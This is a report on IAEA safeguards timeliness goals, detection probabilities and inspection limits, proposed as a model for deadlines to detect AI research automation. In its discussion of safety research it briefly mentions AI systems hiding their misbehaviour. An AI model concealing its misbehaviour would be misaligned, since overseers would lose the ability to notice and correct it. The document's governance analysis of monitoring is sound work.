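# Nuclear safeguards timeliness goals as a model for deadlines to detect AI research automation

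## What is a timeliness goal, and what would one mean for AI research?

A timeliness goal is the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) target for how soon inspectors should detect a state's sudden removal of nuclear material from peaceful use. The agency uses the target to plan inspections and bases it on an estimate of how long the state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The goals in the IAEA's 2001 glossary therefore range from one month for material that is nearly ready for a weapon to one year for material that needs much more work.

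Similar reasoning might apply to AI research. If AI systems take over the work of improving AI, progress could become so fast that companies and governments have no time to deal with new dangers. The deadline for noticing this automation could then depend on how long the dangerous step would take.

### What safeguards are for

The IAEA was founded in 1957 to promote the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure that its own help served no military purpose. Its inspection work expanded under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and agree to let the IAEA check that they comply. The checks are necessary because these parties retain the right to nuclear energy, and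 some of the material in a civil nuclear programme can also be used in a weapon.

The IAEA (2022) defines safeguards as the technical means it uses to verify that states keep their commitments. Each state declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of what enters, leaves and remains in each part of a plant. Inspectors compare these accounts with their own measurements and rely on seals and cameras between visits. They are looking for diversion, the removal of material from peaceful activities for weapons or "for purposes unknown". The IAEA therefore does not have to prove that a state is building a bomb, only that material has left peaceful use without explanation.

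The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually cited as INFCIRC/153, is the template for safeguards agreements under the NPT. Paragraph 28 gives the objective of safeguards as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear ...", along with deterrence "by the risk of early detection".

Inspectors cannot plan visits around words like "timely" and "significant", so the agency had to define them with numbers. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material from which a state might make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium it is 8 kg. For "timely", the agency started from conversion time, the estimated time needed to turn a given form of material into the metal components of a weapon. IAEA (1983) explains that the agency provisionally set detection times of the same order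 of magnitude as conversion times, and that such numbers depend on policy as well as physics.

Before the agency existed, the Acheson–Lilienthal Plan, an American proposal of 1945–46 for international control of atomic energy, called for "early, unambiguous and reliable signals" that a nation was moving towards atomic warfare.

Deterrence depends on how a government considering diversion weighs the chance of discovery against the penalty. According to the IAEA booklet, the risk of discovery should be high enough that a government set on nuclear weapons would prefer another route, such as leaving the NPT openly on three months' notice. Other governments would then see what was happening.

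The agency has no power to stop a diversion. Its Board of Governors can demand that a state correct the violation, and it can suspend assistance and report the matter to the United Nations Security Council. Any further response depends on other governments, which have been very reluctant to say in advance what sanctions they would impose. The value of detection depends on whether those governments use the time it gives them to act.

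### What research automation is

Research automation means AI systems doing AI research and development that people used to do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into four activities: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Automation comes in degrees. A researcher may ask an AI system for hypotheses and do everything else themselves, or a company may give all four activities to a team of AI agents.

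The reason to expect faster progress is a feedback loop. Researchers use an AI system to write code and test ideas, so improvements arrive sooner. The improved system can take on more of the research, so later improvements may arrive sooner still. A company can also run many copies of an automated researcher at once, day and night, if it has enough chips.

A limited supply of chips could weaken the loop, because experiments need computing power and adding automated researchers does not by itself supply more of it. Organisations also lose time fitting AI into their work. Chan and colleagues still find at least some speed-up plausible.

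Faster progress would bring both benefits and dangers sooner, but safety research and regulation might not keep pace. Safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. Legislatures and regulators already take years to understand and respond to a new technology.

Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) call the resulting delay "adaptation lag" in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. They point out that the US and British governments' AI safety and security institutes tested models before public release but had no way to track the systems companies used internally. Research automation happens inside companies, so a government could learn of it late.

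The same paper sets separate thresholds for automation and danger. AI agents cross the automation threshold when they automate most of a company's internal research, and the danger threshold when they can improve rapidly to catastrophic capabilities with little computing power and little human help. Clymer and colleagues think AI may never cross the danger threshold. If it does, a warning could help during the interval between a defined level of research automation and a defined dangerous capability. This interval, the time to danger, is the AI counterpart of conversion time.

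### The condition that a useful warning must meet

A warning is useful only if enough time remains to act on it:

**detection time + response time < time to the harmful result**

All the times start from the same event. Detection time runs from the event to its discovery. Response time is the time people need after discovery to decide on an action and make it effective.

A house fire shows how the condition works. Suppose smoke will block the stairs three minutes after a fire starts, and the family needs ninety seconds to wake up and get out. If the alarm sounds after one minute, they have thirty seconds to spare. If it sounds after two minutes, they are thirty seconds too late, even though the alarm correctly detected the fire. The detection deadline is the latest time the alarm can sound and still leave enough time to escape, which here is three minutes minus ninety seconds, or ninety seconds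 after the fire starts.

Now suppose the family needs four minutes to get out. Even the most sensitive alarm would not warn them early enough, so they need a quicker way out or doors that hold back the smoke.

Unlike this calculation, the IAEA's rule does not subtract a response time, and it roughly matches detection time to conversion time. There is some slack, because conversion time ends with finished metal components and excludes the time needed to move the material and assemble the device. Even so, an inspector could meet the goal and leave governments very little time to act.

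For AI research, detection may also have two stages. The company doing the research will probably notice the change first, and an outside authority may not know until the company tells it. A rule would then need a reporting deadline as well, to limit the time between discovering an event and telling the authority. The longer a company takes to decide whether to report, the less time the government has to respond.

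*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), contains the closest published AI version of the inequality. In his model, two rival countries agree to pause the development of more capable AI. If the trailing country secretly resumes, the leader must detect this and restart its own programme before its rival catches up. The detection delay plus the restart delay must therefore be shorter than the catch-up time, unless the pause is due to end sooner.

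Gan finds that one fixed deadline would not work for a long pause. Computing power keeps growing while AI capabilities stand still, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. In his example, the catch-up time is 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Detection within 12 months would therefore be soon enough at the start of the pause. But if a rival started cheating after one year and the other country found out ten months later, the 12-month deadline would be met and the rival would already have caught up. These figures are illustrative and are not estimates of what any country could do.

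Nuclear deadlines have been much more stable. The IAEA's 2022 glossary lists the same conversion times as its 2001 edition. A deadline for AI research might need revision every few months if the time to danger shrinks as Gan's catch-up time does.

### Pairing the terms

The table pairs the nuclear terms with possible AI counterparts. These pairings are proposals to be tested, and the last column gives the main doubt about each.

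| Nuclear safeguards | Candidate for AI research | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion of declared material | Research automation reaching a defined level | Diversion breaks a promise; automation generally does not |
| Significant quantity, such as 8 kg of plutonium | A threshold for automation, perhaps based on the acceleration factor (the current rate of AI progress divided by the rate before AI contributed much to the research) | There is no agreed unit |
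| Conversion time | Time to danger | Weapon-making follows known steps; the path to dangerous AI is a forecast |
| Timeliness goal | Detection deadline | The time to danger may be shorter than the response time |
| Material accounts, seals and cameras | Records of staff time, computing use and spending | The records may track automation poorly |
| Report to the Board and the Security Council | Report to a government by a reporting deadline | It is unclear who would act, and with what powers |

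Measurement is the most serious difficulty. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes IAEA safeguards as the most frequently cited model for international AI governance, but points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes. It argues that AI capabilities have no equivalent measure, and that without one, an "IAEA for AI" would copy the institution but lack the measurements its knowledge depends on.

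The IAEA's own history supports this objection. Its 1983 booklet lists ease of measurement among the reasons international safeguards began with nuclear material rather than with conventional explosives, poison gas or bacteria. In the early years, nuclear material was also scarce, expensive and confined to a few countries.

Chan and colleagues offer a partial answer by proposing that companies track measures such as how researchers spend their time, how the company divides its computing power, and how much of the research budget goes on capital. They accept that no single measure tracks automation perfectly and recommend using several together. That might be enough to show a large change, but it is much less exact than weighing plutonium.

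The legal position is different too. A state that diverts plutonium is breaking an agreement and has strong reason to hide it. Leading AI companies say openly that they want to automate their research, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he expects an automated AI researcher by 2028. Someone monitoring research automation would mostly be trying to find out how far a declared plan had progressed, which the company itself might not know exactly. Paragraph 28 also aims to deter diversion, and that aim has no counterpart for AI research until there is a rule that a company could break.

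Research automation may also be too gradual to fit the nuclear pattern. The IAEA designed its timeliness goals for abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity all at once. A state that takes small amounts over a long period needs time to collect enough for a weapon, so the IAEA concludes in its booklet that short detection times are unnecessary in that case. Automation could also build up slowly but still lead to very rapid progress at the end. A slow start would then not justify a longer deadline, and it would be hard to say when the detection period began.

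### What others have proposed

No government, company or international body appears to have adopted a detection deadline for research automation on the IAEA's model, and no published proposal seems to apply the timeliness goals to it by name. Writers on AI governance have borrowed other parts of the nuclear system. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argued that states must be able to catch violators quickly and reliably, but he was writing about specialised chips and the training of large models. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assessed 24 of the agency's tools for use with AI. The three she discusses at length are all ways to gather information: a database of public information, voluntary reporting and inventories of equipment.

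Clymer and colleagues want AI developers to "rapidly" disclose to their home governments any potentially catastrophic risk that arises from AI-accelerated research, but they do not say how many days developers would have.

The nearest ideas that involve a length of time are breakout time, which is how long an actor would need to go from a permitted position to a prohibited capability, and Gan's similar catch-up time. The essay *AI Breakout Time* proposes limiting permitted AI so that even a skilled, well-funded team would need at least a set time to reach gravely dangerous capabilities.

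## How does the IAEA decide how quickly a diversion must be found?

The IAEA bases its timeliness goals on significant quantities and conversion times, and inspects often enough to meet them. For decades it applied the same figures to every state. It now allows more time in states where it has found no sign of hidden nuclear work, and plans its inspections of many states individually.

### How much material counts

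Small discrepancies are normal in any plant that handles nuclear material, because measurements are imperfect and some material sticks to pipes or leaves with the waste. The IAEA therefore concentrates on losses large enough to matter for a weapon, which it measures in units called significant quantities. A significant quantity includes an allowance for manufacturing losses, so it differs from a critical mass, which is the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

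The significant quantity depends on how much processing the material still needs. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are direct-use materials, which a state could put into a weapon without further enrichment or time in a reactor. The IAEA sets the significant quantity at 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, at 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Uranium counts as highly enriched when at least 20% of it is uranium-235, so a significant quantity could be about 28 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment or 125 kg at 20%.

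Low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel of power reactors, is an indirect-use material because a state would have to enrich it further before using it in a weapon. Enrichment leaves some uranium-235 behind in the waste, so the state must start with more of it than the weapon will contain. The significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235 for low-enriched uranium and 10 tonnes of uranium for natural uranium, which is only about 0.7% uranium-235.

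Not all of these figures are cautious. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, Cochran (2005) calculated that about 0.6 tonnes of typical reactor fuel, enriched to 4%, could yield roughly one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium. With 1.1 tonnes, a state could produce the same amount with half the enrichment work by wasting more of the uranium. Those amounts of fuel contain about 25 kg and 46 kg of uranium-235, well below the IAEA's figure of 75 kg.

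Cochran and his colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had also argued that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about one-eighth as large. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) reports that some experts favour a reduction because modern weapons use less material than early ones. Inspectors would then have to find smaller losses, and might have less time to do so, since a state can process a small amount faster than a large one.

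### How long the material takes to convert

The IAEA next estimates the conversion time for each kind of material. The table shows these estimates beside the significant quantities and the timeliness goals in the IAEA's 2001 glossary.

| Material diverted | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
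| Unirradiated compounds of these metals, including fresh fuel that contains plutonium | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The times differ because the materials need different amounts of work. A state with plutonium metal only has to shape it. A state with plutonium oxide must turn it into metal first. Irradiated fuel, which has been in a reactor, is so radioactive that workers must separate the plutonium behind heavy shielding, a process called reprocessing. Low-enriched uranium has to go through an enrichment plant. Unirradiated compounds take one to three weeks, with pure compounds tending towards the lower end and mixtures and scrap towards the upper end.

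Cochran compared the IAEA's shortest estimate, 7–10 days, with the production of the bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima. The Los Alamos laboratory received the last of the uranium metal for that bomb in July 1945 and, by his reckoning, turned it into finished components in nine days or less. He therefore considered the IAEA's estimate reasonable.

All the estimates assume that the state has prepared everything except the nuclear material. It already has every plant it needs to convert the material in secret, and it has tested its methods, perhaps by making dummy parts from a substitute metal. It has also made, assembled and tested the weapon's non-nuclear parts.

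These assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. The IAEA imagines a government that plans the whole sequence to finish at least one weapon before anyone finds out, and so has good reason to leave the diversion until everything else is ready. If the government removed plutonium from an inspected store before starting to build a workshop, inspectors would have months to notice the loss.

The IAEA's one to three months for irradiated fuel covers processing but not building the plant, which makes a large difference. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study of a small, hastily built reprocessing plant. The study concluded that a state could have the plant running four to six months after starting construction and produce its first 10 kg of plutonium about a week later.

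Conversion time also leaves out transport, assembly and later steps such as fitting the weapon to a missile, so the estimate is shorter than the time most states would need.

Anyone estimating a time to danger for AI research would have to make a similar choice. When automation reached the chosen level, a company might already have all the chips and software it needed, or it might need many months to obtain them. A pessimistic estimate would assume that the company already had them.

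### From conversion times to goals

The goals only roughly match the conversion times. For irradiated fuel and low-enriched uranium, the IAEA used the upper end of the range. For unirradiated direct-use material, it chose one month, which is longer than the conversion time of either the metal or its compounds. A state that diverted plutonium metal immediately after an inspection could finish the weapon parts about three weeks before the month ended. This is one reason Cochran considers the goals too long.

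The numbers came from the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a panel of outside experts that advises the IAEA's Director General. It worked on the problem for several years and, according to Cochran, decided that the agency needed four numbers:

- the significant quantity;
- the detection time;
- the detection probability, or the chance that inspectors will find a diversion that has happened;
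- the false alarm probability, or the chance that their tests will point to a diversion that has not happened.

SAGSI submitted its values in 1977, describing them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, and the IAEA accepted them on that basis. They were never binding on states or the agency. The IAEA later included them in its glossary, which has no legal force.

A deadline means little without the probabilities of detection and false alarm. An agency could promise to find a diversion within a month and expect to succeed only one time in five. It could also meet any deadline by raising the alarm constantly, but governments would soon stop listening.

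### Sudden and gradual diversion

The timeliness goals apply to abrupt diversion. The IAEA calls the gradual removal of small amounts protracted diversion. It distinguishes the two by the material balance period, the time between two full stocktakes at a plant. In 2001 it called a diversion abrupt if the state took a significant quantity in less than one such period. In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA describes abrupt diversion as a single action, and a smaller amount may also count if it makes up a large part of the plant's stock.

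Inspectors look for protracted diversion by checking the stocktake, comparing the amount of material in the plant's records with the amount found there. The difference is called material unaccounted for. Suppose the records show 500 kg of plutonium and the stocktake finds 497 kg. If the standard deviation of the measurements is 2 kg, the 3 kg difference could easily be measurement error. A difference of 9 kg would be more than four standard deviations and would need an explanation.

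This method works less well in very large plants, where even a small percentage error can hide the loss of a significant quantity. Carlson and colleagues describe reprocessing plants that handle so much plutonium that accounting alone could not reveal the loss of 8 kg over a year. Inspectors there have to rely more on other measures, such as cameras and instruments that monitor the process.

A yearly stocktake would come far too late to catch an abrupt diversion of plutonium, so inspectors also visit between stocktakes. On these visits they may count items, examine seals and review camera recordings.

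The IAEA's inspection goal for a plant has a quantity component and a timeliness component. To meet the quantity component, inspectors must be able to conclude that, during the material balance period, nobody diverted a significant quantity and the plant did not secretly produce or separate direct-use material. To meet the timeliness component, they must be able to conclude that there was no abrupt diversion of a significant quantity during the calendar year.

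The 2001 rules also required inspectors to resolve any anomaly involving a significant quantity of material in good time. A plant could therefore miss the goal because of an unexplained discrepancy in its records, even if no material had left the site. This gave the agency a reason to resolve anomalies quickly as well as detect them.

### Turning a goal into an inspection schedule

Suppose an inspection always reveals a missing significant quantity. A state that wanted as much time as possible before detection would take the material just after the inspectors left, and they would discover the loss on their next visit. The longest possible delay is then the interval between visits. A one-month goal requires about 12 inspections a year, a three-month goal four, and a one-year goal one.

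The IAEA's *Safeguards Criteria*, a set of detailed rules it developed between 1988 and 1995, specified how often and how thoroughly inspectors should check the material at each type of plant.

Inspections can miss a diversion, partly because inspectors usually measure only a sample of the items in a store. Suppose a store holds 100 sealed containers and a state has replaced the contents of ten with something harmless. Inspectors who open three containers at random have a 27% chance of picking at least one of the ten. The chance rises to 53% if they open seven and to just over 90% if they open 20.

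Inspectors who pick a substitute must then recognise it when they measure it. If they have a 50% chance of picking a substitute and their instrument identifies it 80% of the time, the chance of detection is 40%.

Repeated checks improve the odds. If each check finds a diversion with probability *p*, it misses with probability 1 − *p*. If the checks are independent, the chance that *k* checks in a row all miss is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

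**chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

If each check has a 50% chance of detecting a diversion (*p* = 0.5), two checks give a 75% chance, three give 87.5% and four give about 94%. If the checks are a month apart, inspectors may not reach 94% until four months after the diversion. To reach it within one month, they would have to check about once a week.

The next table shows how the quality of a check affects the schedule. For each of the IAEA's standard detection probabilities for sampling (90%, 50% and 20%), it lists the number of independent checks needed for at least a 90% chance of detection. The intervals are illustrative and do not describe the agency's actual practice.

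| Chance that one check finds the diversion | Checks needed | Interval for a one-month goal | Interval for a three-month goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1 month | 3 months |
| 50% | 4 | About 1 week | About 3 weeks |
| 20% | 11 | Less than 3 days | About 8 days |

A weak check can therefore meet a short deadline only if inspectors repeat it very often. The formula also overstates how well repeated checks work when the same trick defeats all of them. If inspectors miss a dummy fuel assembly with one instrument, they will probably miss it again with the same instrument. A state may also falsify its records, or borrow material from another plant while inspectors are present. The IAEA sometimes inspects several plants at the same time to avoid counting borrowed material twice.

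The IAEA also considers how long evidence of an event would last when it calculates the chance of detecting that event. If a plant could remove all traces of a forbidden activity within a week, inspectors who came once a month would often arrive too late to see them.

More frequent checks also produce more false alarms. In 2001 the IAEA usually set the false alarm probability of its statistical tests at 5% or less. An agency that carried out 12 independent tests a year at 5% would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm, even if nothing was wrong that year. At 1%, which the IAEA gives as an example in its 2022 glossary, the chance falls to 11%. Inspectors have to investigate each alarm, so the false alarm rate affects how many tests they can run.

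The model safeguards agreement also requires the agency to keep the number and length of its routine inspections to the minimum needed for effective safeguards. The agency may make only one routine inspection a year at a plant with very little nuclear material. It may spend up to 50 person-days a year inspecting a reactor. The limits are much higher for plants with large amounts of plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, where inspectors may be present continuously.

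The agency normally gives states notice of a routine inspection, at least 24 hours for plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% and a week for others. It may make some visits without notice. It can also choose dates at random, so a state cannot plan a diversion for the day after inspectors leave. Random visits create a risk of discovery on any day, but they do not guarantee a maximum delay.

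Equipment can monitor a facility for some of the time between inspectors' visits. A camera may record a diversion as it happens, but nobody will know until someone looks at the recording. The IAEA now receives data from some instruments directly at its headquarters in Vienna, so it doesn't have to wait for an inspector to collect them.

### Longer goals for some states

The standard goals concern material that a state has declared. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been developing nuclear weapons at sites it had not declared. The IAEA realised it also had to look for hidden material and plants. In 1997 its Board of Governors approved the model for an additional protocol, a supplementary agreement under which a state gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

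If a state has an additional protocol and the agency finds no sign of diversion or undeclared nuclear work, the agency can conclude that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful use. It calls this the broader conclusion and first drew one in 1999.

The broader conclusion weakens the pessimistic assumption that a state already has a secret reprocessing plant. A state without one would have to build it before it could use the plutonium in its spent fuel, so the IAEA accepted longer detection times in states with the broader conclusion. According to Carlson and colleagues, it extended the goal from three months to 12 for spent fuel, and from one month to three for fresh mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium and uranium.

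Construction time alone does not seem to justify the extension to 12 months. Oak Ridge's upper estimate for building a small reprocessing plant is six months, and converting the material takes another three, for a total of nine. A 12-month goal also relies on the agency's chance of noticing the secret plant before the diversion or soon after it. If the broader conclusion were wrong and the plant already existed, the longer goal would give the state extra time.

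Later, on SAGSI's advice, the agency stopped using the criteria that contained these longer goals. By then it had begun to plan inspections around each state's particular route to a weapon.

### Planning for each state separately

A state-level approach is the IAEA's inspection plan for a whole country. The Director General explained the method to the Board of Governors in *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013).

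The method begins with acquisition path analysis. Analysts list every technically plausible way the state could obtain a significant quantity of metal for a weapon. They consider the state's plants and skills, but not whether its government wants a bomb. They divide each path into steps and rank the paths by importance. They then decide what inspectors should try to detect on each path, choose suitable checks and put them in an annual plan.

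The IAEA gives the example of a state whose only nuclear plant is a reactor. The state could divert spent fuel and extract the plutonium at an undeclared plant, so inspectors would look for signs of reprocessing as well as missing fuel. They might take environmental samples at research institutes, ask to visit other sites and study the state's published research. A state with an enrichment plant could take other paths, which would need other checks.

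Analysts also consider the quality of the state's own accounting, its cooperation with inspectors and whether the agency can visit at short notice, but politics is not among the six factors they may use.

Inspectors can detect each path at several steps. Suppose they have a 50% chance of noticing that fuel is missing, a 50% chance of detecting the reprocessing and a 20% chance of discovering the workshop that shapes the metal. If these chances are independent, the probability that inspectors miss all three steps is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 20%. They have an 80% chance of detecting at least one step, although a discovery at the workshop might come very late.

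The agency can set a detection target, such as a required probability of finding the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. This target serves the same purpose as the old timeliness goal, but the period and the probability can differ from state to state.

The change has been gradual. In 2013 the IAEA used state-level approaches for 53 states, all of which had received the broader conclusion. In other states with comprehensive agreements, it still decided how much to inspect declared plants mainly by the *Safeguards Criteria*. Carlson and colleagues found that 11 states with additional protocols and nuclear plants were still waiting for the broader conclusion in 2018. The agency's findings about declared material in those states still depended on the older approach.

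### What changed in the 2022 glossary

The IAEA's definition of detection time reflects this shift. In 2001 it was the maximum time that might elapse between a diversion and its detection. In 2022 it became an estimate of the time available to detect a step on an acquisition path, for example from the diversion to the end of the path. Under the newer definition, the agency estimates how long the state would need and uses that estimate to decide how often to carry out its checks.

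Suppose a state spends five months building a secret reprocessing plant, then diverts spent fuel, takes eight weeks to extract the plutonium and finishes the metal parts two weeks later. The 2001 definition counts time from the diversion. Under the 2022 definition, inspectors have until the state finishes the parts. That gives them about seven months to detect the construction and ten weeks to detect the diversion, but only two weeks if they miss everything until the state begins to shape the metal.

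The 2022 edition drops the entry for the timeliness detection goal, where the 2001 edition listed one month, three months and one year, and its chapter on safeguards concepts does not repeat those figures. It still contains the significant quantities and conversion times, and the IAEA explains there that it uses conversion time to set detection requirements under the *Safeguards Criteria*. Another entry still links the frequency of inspections to "timeliness detection goals". The old goals therefore still seem to have some influence, particularly for states without the broader conclusion, but they are no longer a universal standard.

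Carlson and colleagues argue that the agency needs a new way to set its timeliness requirements. They suggest starting from the estimated time a state would need to complete a major acquisition path, given its nuclear industry and technical skills. The agency would evaluate every state at least once a year but would not have to inspect every plant that often. It would choose which plants to inspect at random or by their importance to the path.

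AI companies also differ in their computing power, staff and methods, so a separate estimate for each company might be more accurate than one deadline for all. The IAEA's experience suggests that separate estimates would also be less transparent and could raise suspicions of bias. Under the *Safeguards Criteria*, plants of the same type received the same inspections in every country, so governments and plant operators knew what to expect. A state-level approach, by contrast, is an internal document. Between 2012 and 2014, several governments objected that the new system was poorly explained and could lead to subjective or politically motivated conclusions. The IAEA's General Conference eventually required the agency to consult each state about its plan, but Carlson and colleagues still found too little public information to judge how well the system was working.

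## Have the IAEA's goals given enough warning to act?

The goals have probably not given enough warning for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the materials closest to a weapon. A state could turn either into weapon parts before the next monthly inspection, and governments took years to respond in the case of Iran. The goals also relied on measurements that large plants cannot make accurately enough, and on states declaring all their material, which Iraq did not do. Defenders of the system reply that the goals were only planning aids, and that inspections can discourage diversion even if detection comes late.

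### Too long for the material, too short for diplomacy

In his 2005 critique, Cochran objected that the one-month goal for unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium is longer than the time needed to make bomb components from the metals (7–10 days) or their compounds (one to three weeks). He considers even three weeks a high estimate, because a small shielded workshop could turn enough plutonium oxide for several bombs into metal in a few days.

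His figure of nine days or less for the last parts of the Hiroshima bomb supports the IAEA's estimate for metal. He derived it from production and shipping dates. He estimates that Oak Ridge's enrichment plants had produced about 67 kg of highly enriched uranium by 14 July 1945, only 3 kg more than the bomb contained. Some of the metal would have been lost in manufacture, so Oak Ridge had probably not made enough before that date. Shipments took about two days to reach Los Alamos, and the last finished parts left by plane on the morning of 26 July.

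Suppose inspectors check a store of plutonium metal on 1 March and the state empties it on 2 March. The state finishes its weapon parts between 9 and 12 March. The inspectors return on 1 April and discover the loss about three weeks too late. If the store had held plutonium oxide, the parts would have been ready by 23 March, nine days before the inspection.

The IAEA's 1983 booklet helps to explain the mismatch. The agency allowed detection times of one to three times the conversion time, so a one-month goal just fits a conversion time of ten days. Practical limits also mattered, because a plant has to stop work and clean out its equipment for a full stocktake, which often takes more than 7–10 days. A plant that had to do this every ten days would produce nothing. The agency thought a plant could manage at most four full stocktakes a year, and most operators wanted no more than one or two.

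A shorter goal would not solve the problem. If inspectors came every week, they would discover the loss on 8 March, one to four days before the state finished the parts. Cochran points out that the IAEA's staff would not have time to prepare a report to the Board of Governors, let alone leave the Board time to report to the Security Council. If governments needed 30 days to respond and the state needed ten to make the parts, even detecting the diversion immediately would leave governments 20 days short.

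Cochran therefore thinks the one-month goal is too long to catch the state at work and too short for diplomacy. He recommends setting each goal at the lower end of the conversion time, but does not expect that to be enough. He would also bar states without nuclear weapons from holding a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, having enrichment plants, or reprocessing fuel on any scale. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) repeats his comparison in a set of slides and concludes that timely detection is impossible for metal.

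He also doubts the one-year goal for low-enriched uranium. A state that fed ordinary reactor fuel into a hidden enrichment plant could produce one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium in a year with about 180 P2 centrifuges, or in about three months with four times as many.

His claim that the significant quantities are about eight times too large is harder to assess. The Natural Resources Defense Council's estimates for plutonium range from 1 kg, for a 1-kiloton weapon made by highly capable designers, to 6 kg, for a 20-kiloton weapon made by designers with little technical capability. An eightfold cut, from 8 kg to 1 kg, therefore matches only the lowest estimate. The IAEA accepted in its booklet that states with advanced weapon techniques could use less material, but treated them as special cases.

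A smaller reduction in the significant quantity has stronger support. The US Office of Technology Assessment noted in *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) that the Department of Energy had declared 4 kg of plutonium sufficient for a weapon. Halving the significant quantity to that amount would require more inspections and make the goals harder to meet at plants that handle large amounts of material.

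### How long governments took over Iran

Iran's undeclared nuclear work gives some idea of how long a response can take. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that the country was building an enrichment site at Natanz. The table shows what followed.

| Date | Step | Months since the disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| June 2003 | The IAEA's Director General reports that Iran failed to declare imported uranium and the places where it stored and processed it | 10 |
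| October 2003 | Iran agrees to suspend enrichment and sign an additional protocol | 14 |
| September 2005 | The Board of Governors finds Iran in non-compliance | 37 |
| February 2006 | The Board refers the case to the Security Council | 42 |
| July 2006 | The Council demands that Iran suspend enrichment | 47 |
| December 2006 | The Council imposes sanctions | 52 |

Iran did not report the imported uranium for about 12 years. Larrimore writes in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective* that China confirmed in late 2002 that it had supplied the uranium in 1991. The shipment was 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium, less than a fifth of a significant quantity, so the IAEA's goals would not have required inspectors to detect its loss even if Iran had declared it.

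Larrimore, a retired IAEA official, adds that the Board did not find Iran in non-compliance at its June 2003 meeting. It urged Iran to cooperate and to keep nuclear material out of its pilot enrichment plant. The Board passed seven resolutions on Iran between 2003 and 2006.

These dates do not show how fast governments could act in an emergency, because Iran was still building its enrichment plants in 2002 and governments had time to negotiate. Before the referral, the negotiations led Iran to agree to suspend enrichment, though it later resumed. That agreement took 14 months, which is longer than the IAEA's longest timeliness goal. A detection deadline for AI research would need a realistic estimate of response time, and Iran's case suggests that a few weeks would be optimistic unless governments had agreed beforehand what to do.

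*Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) cites an estimate from 2012, ten years after the disclosure, that Iran could use its declared plants to make enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb in 73 days. Inspectors were visiting about every two weeks, so governments would have had about 59 days to respond if the attempt began just after a visit. With 12 times as many centrifuges, Iran would have needed only two weeks, and the same inspection schedule could have left governments no time to respond.

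### Why large processing plants are the hardest to check

Inspectors can count fuel assemblies at a reactor, but at a reprocessing or fuel fabrication plant they must measure powders, liquids and scrap, which is much less exact.

Cochran calculates that an operator could take up to one significant quantity of plutonium (8 kg) over a year from a pilot reprocessing plant, and the loss would look like ordinary measurement error. Spent fuel from a power reactor is about 1% plutonium, so a pilot plant that reprocesses 80 tonnes a year handles about 800 kg of plutonium. The gap between its records and its stocktake is typically 0.5–1% of that, or 4–8 kg. In a plant ten times larger, an operator could take the same amount in about a month and the loss could still stay hidden.

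Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, draws on a 1990 paper by the physicist Marvin Miller to show how much plutonium would have to disappear before the accounts revealed it reliably. The IAEA's formula was:

**smallest loss that accounting can reliably detect = 3.29 × relative measurement error × plutonium processed**

The factor of 3.29 comes from two requirements. To keep false alarms to 5%, inspectors must set the alarm threshold at 1.645 standard deviations above zero. To have a 95% chance of setting off the alarm, a loss must be 1.645 standard deviations above that threshold.

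Miller applied the formula to Japan's Rokkasho plant, which was designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. A year's fuel would contain roughly 7,500 kg of plutonium, so a 1% error is 75 kg. Multiplying by 3.29 gives about 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities. If someone took 8 kg, the chance of an alarm at the yearly stocktake would rise from 5% to about 6%.

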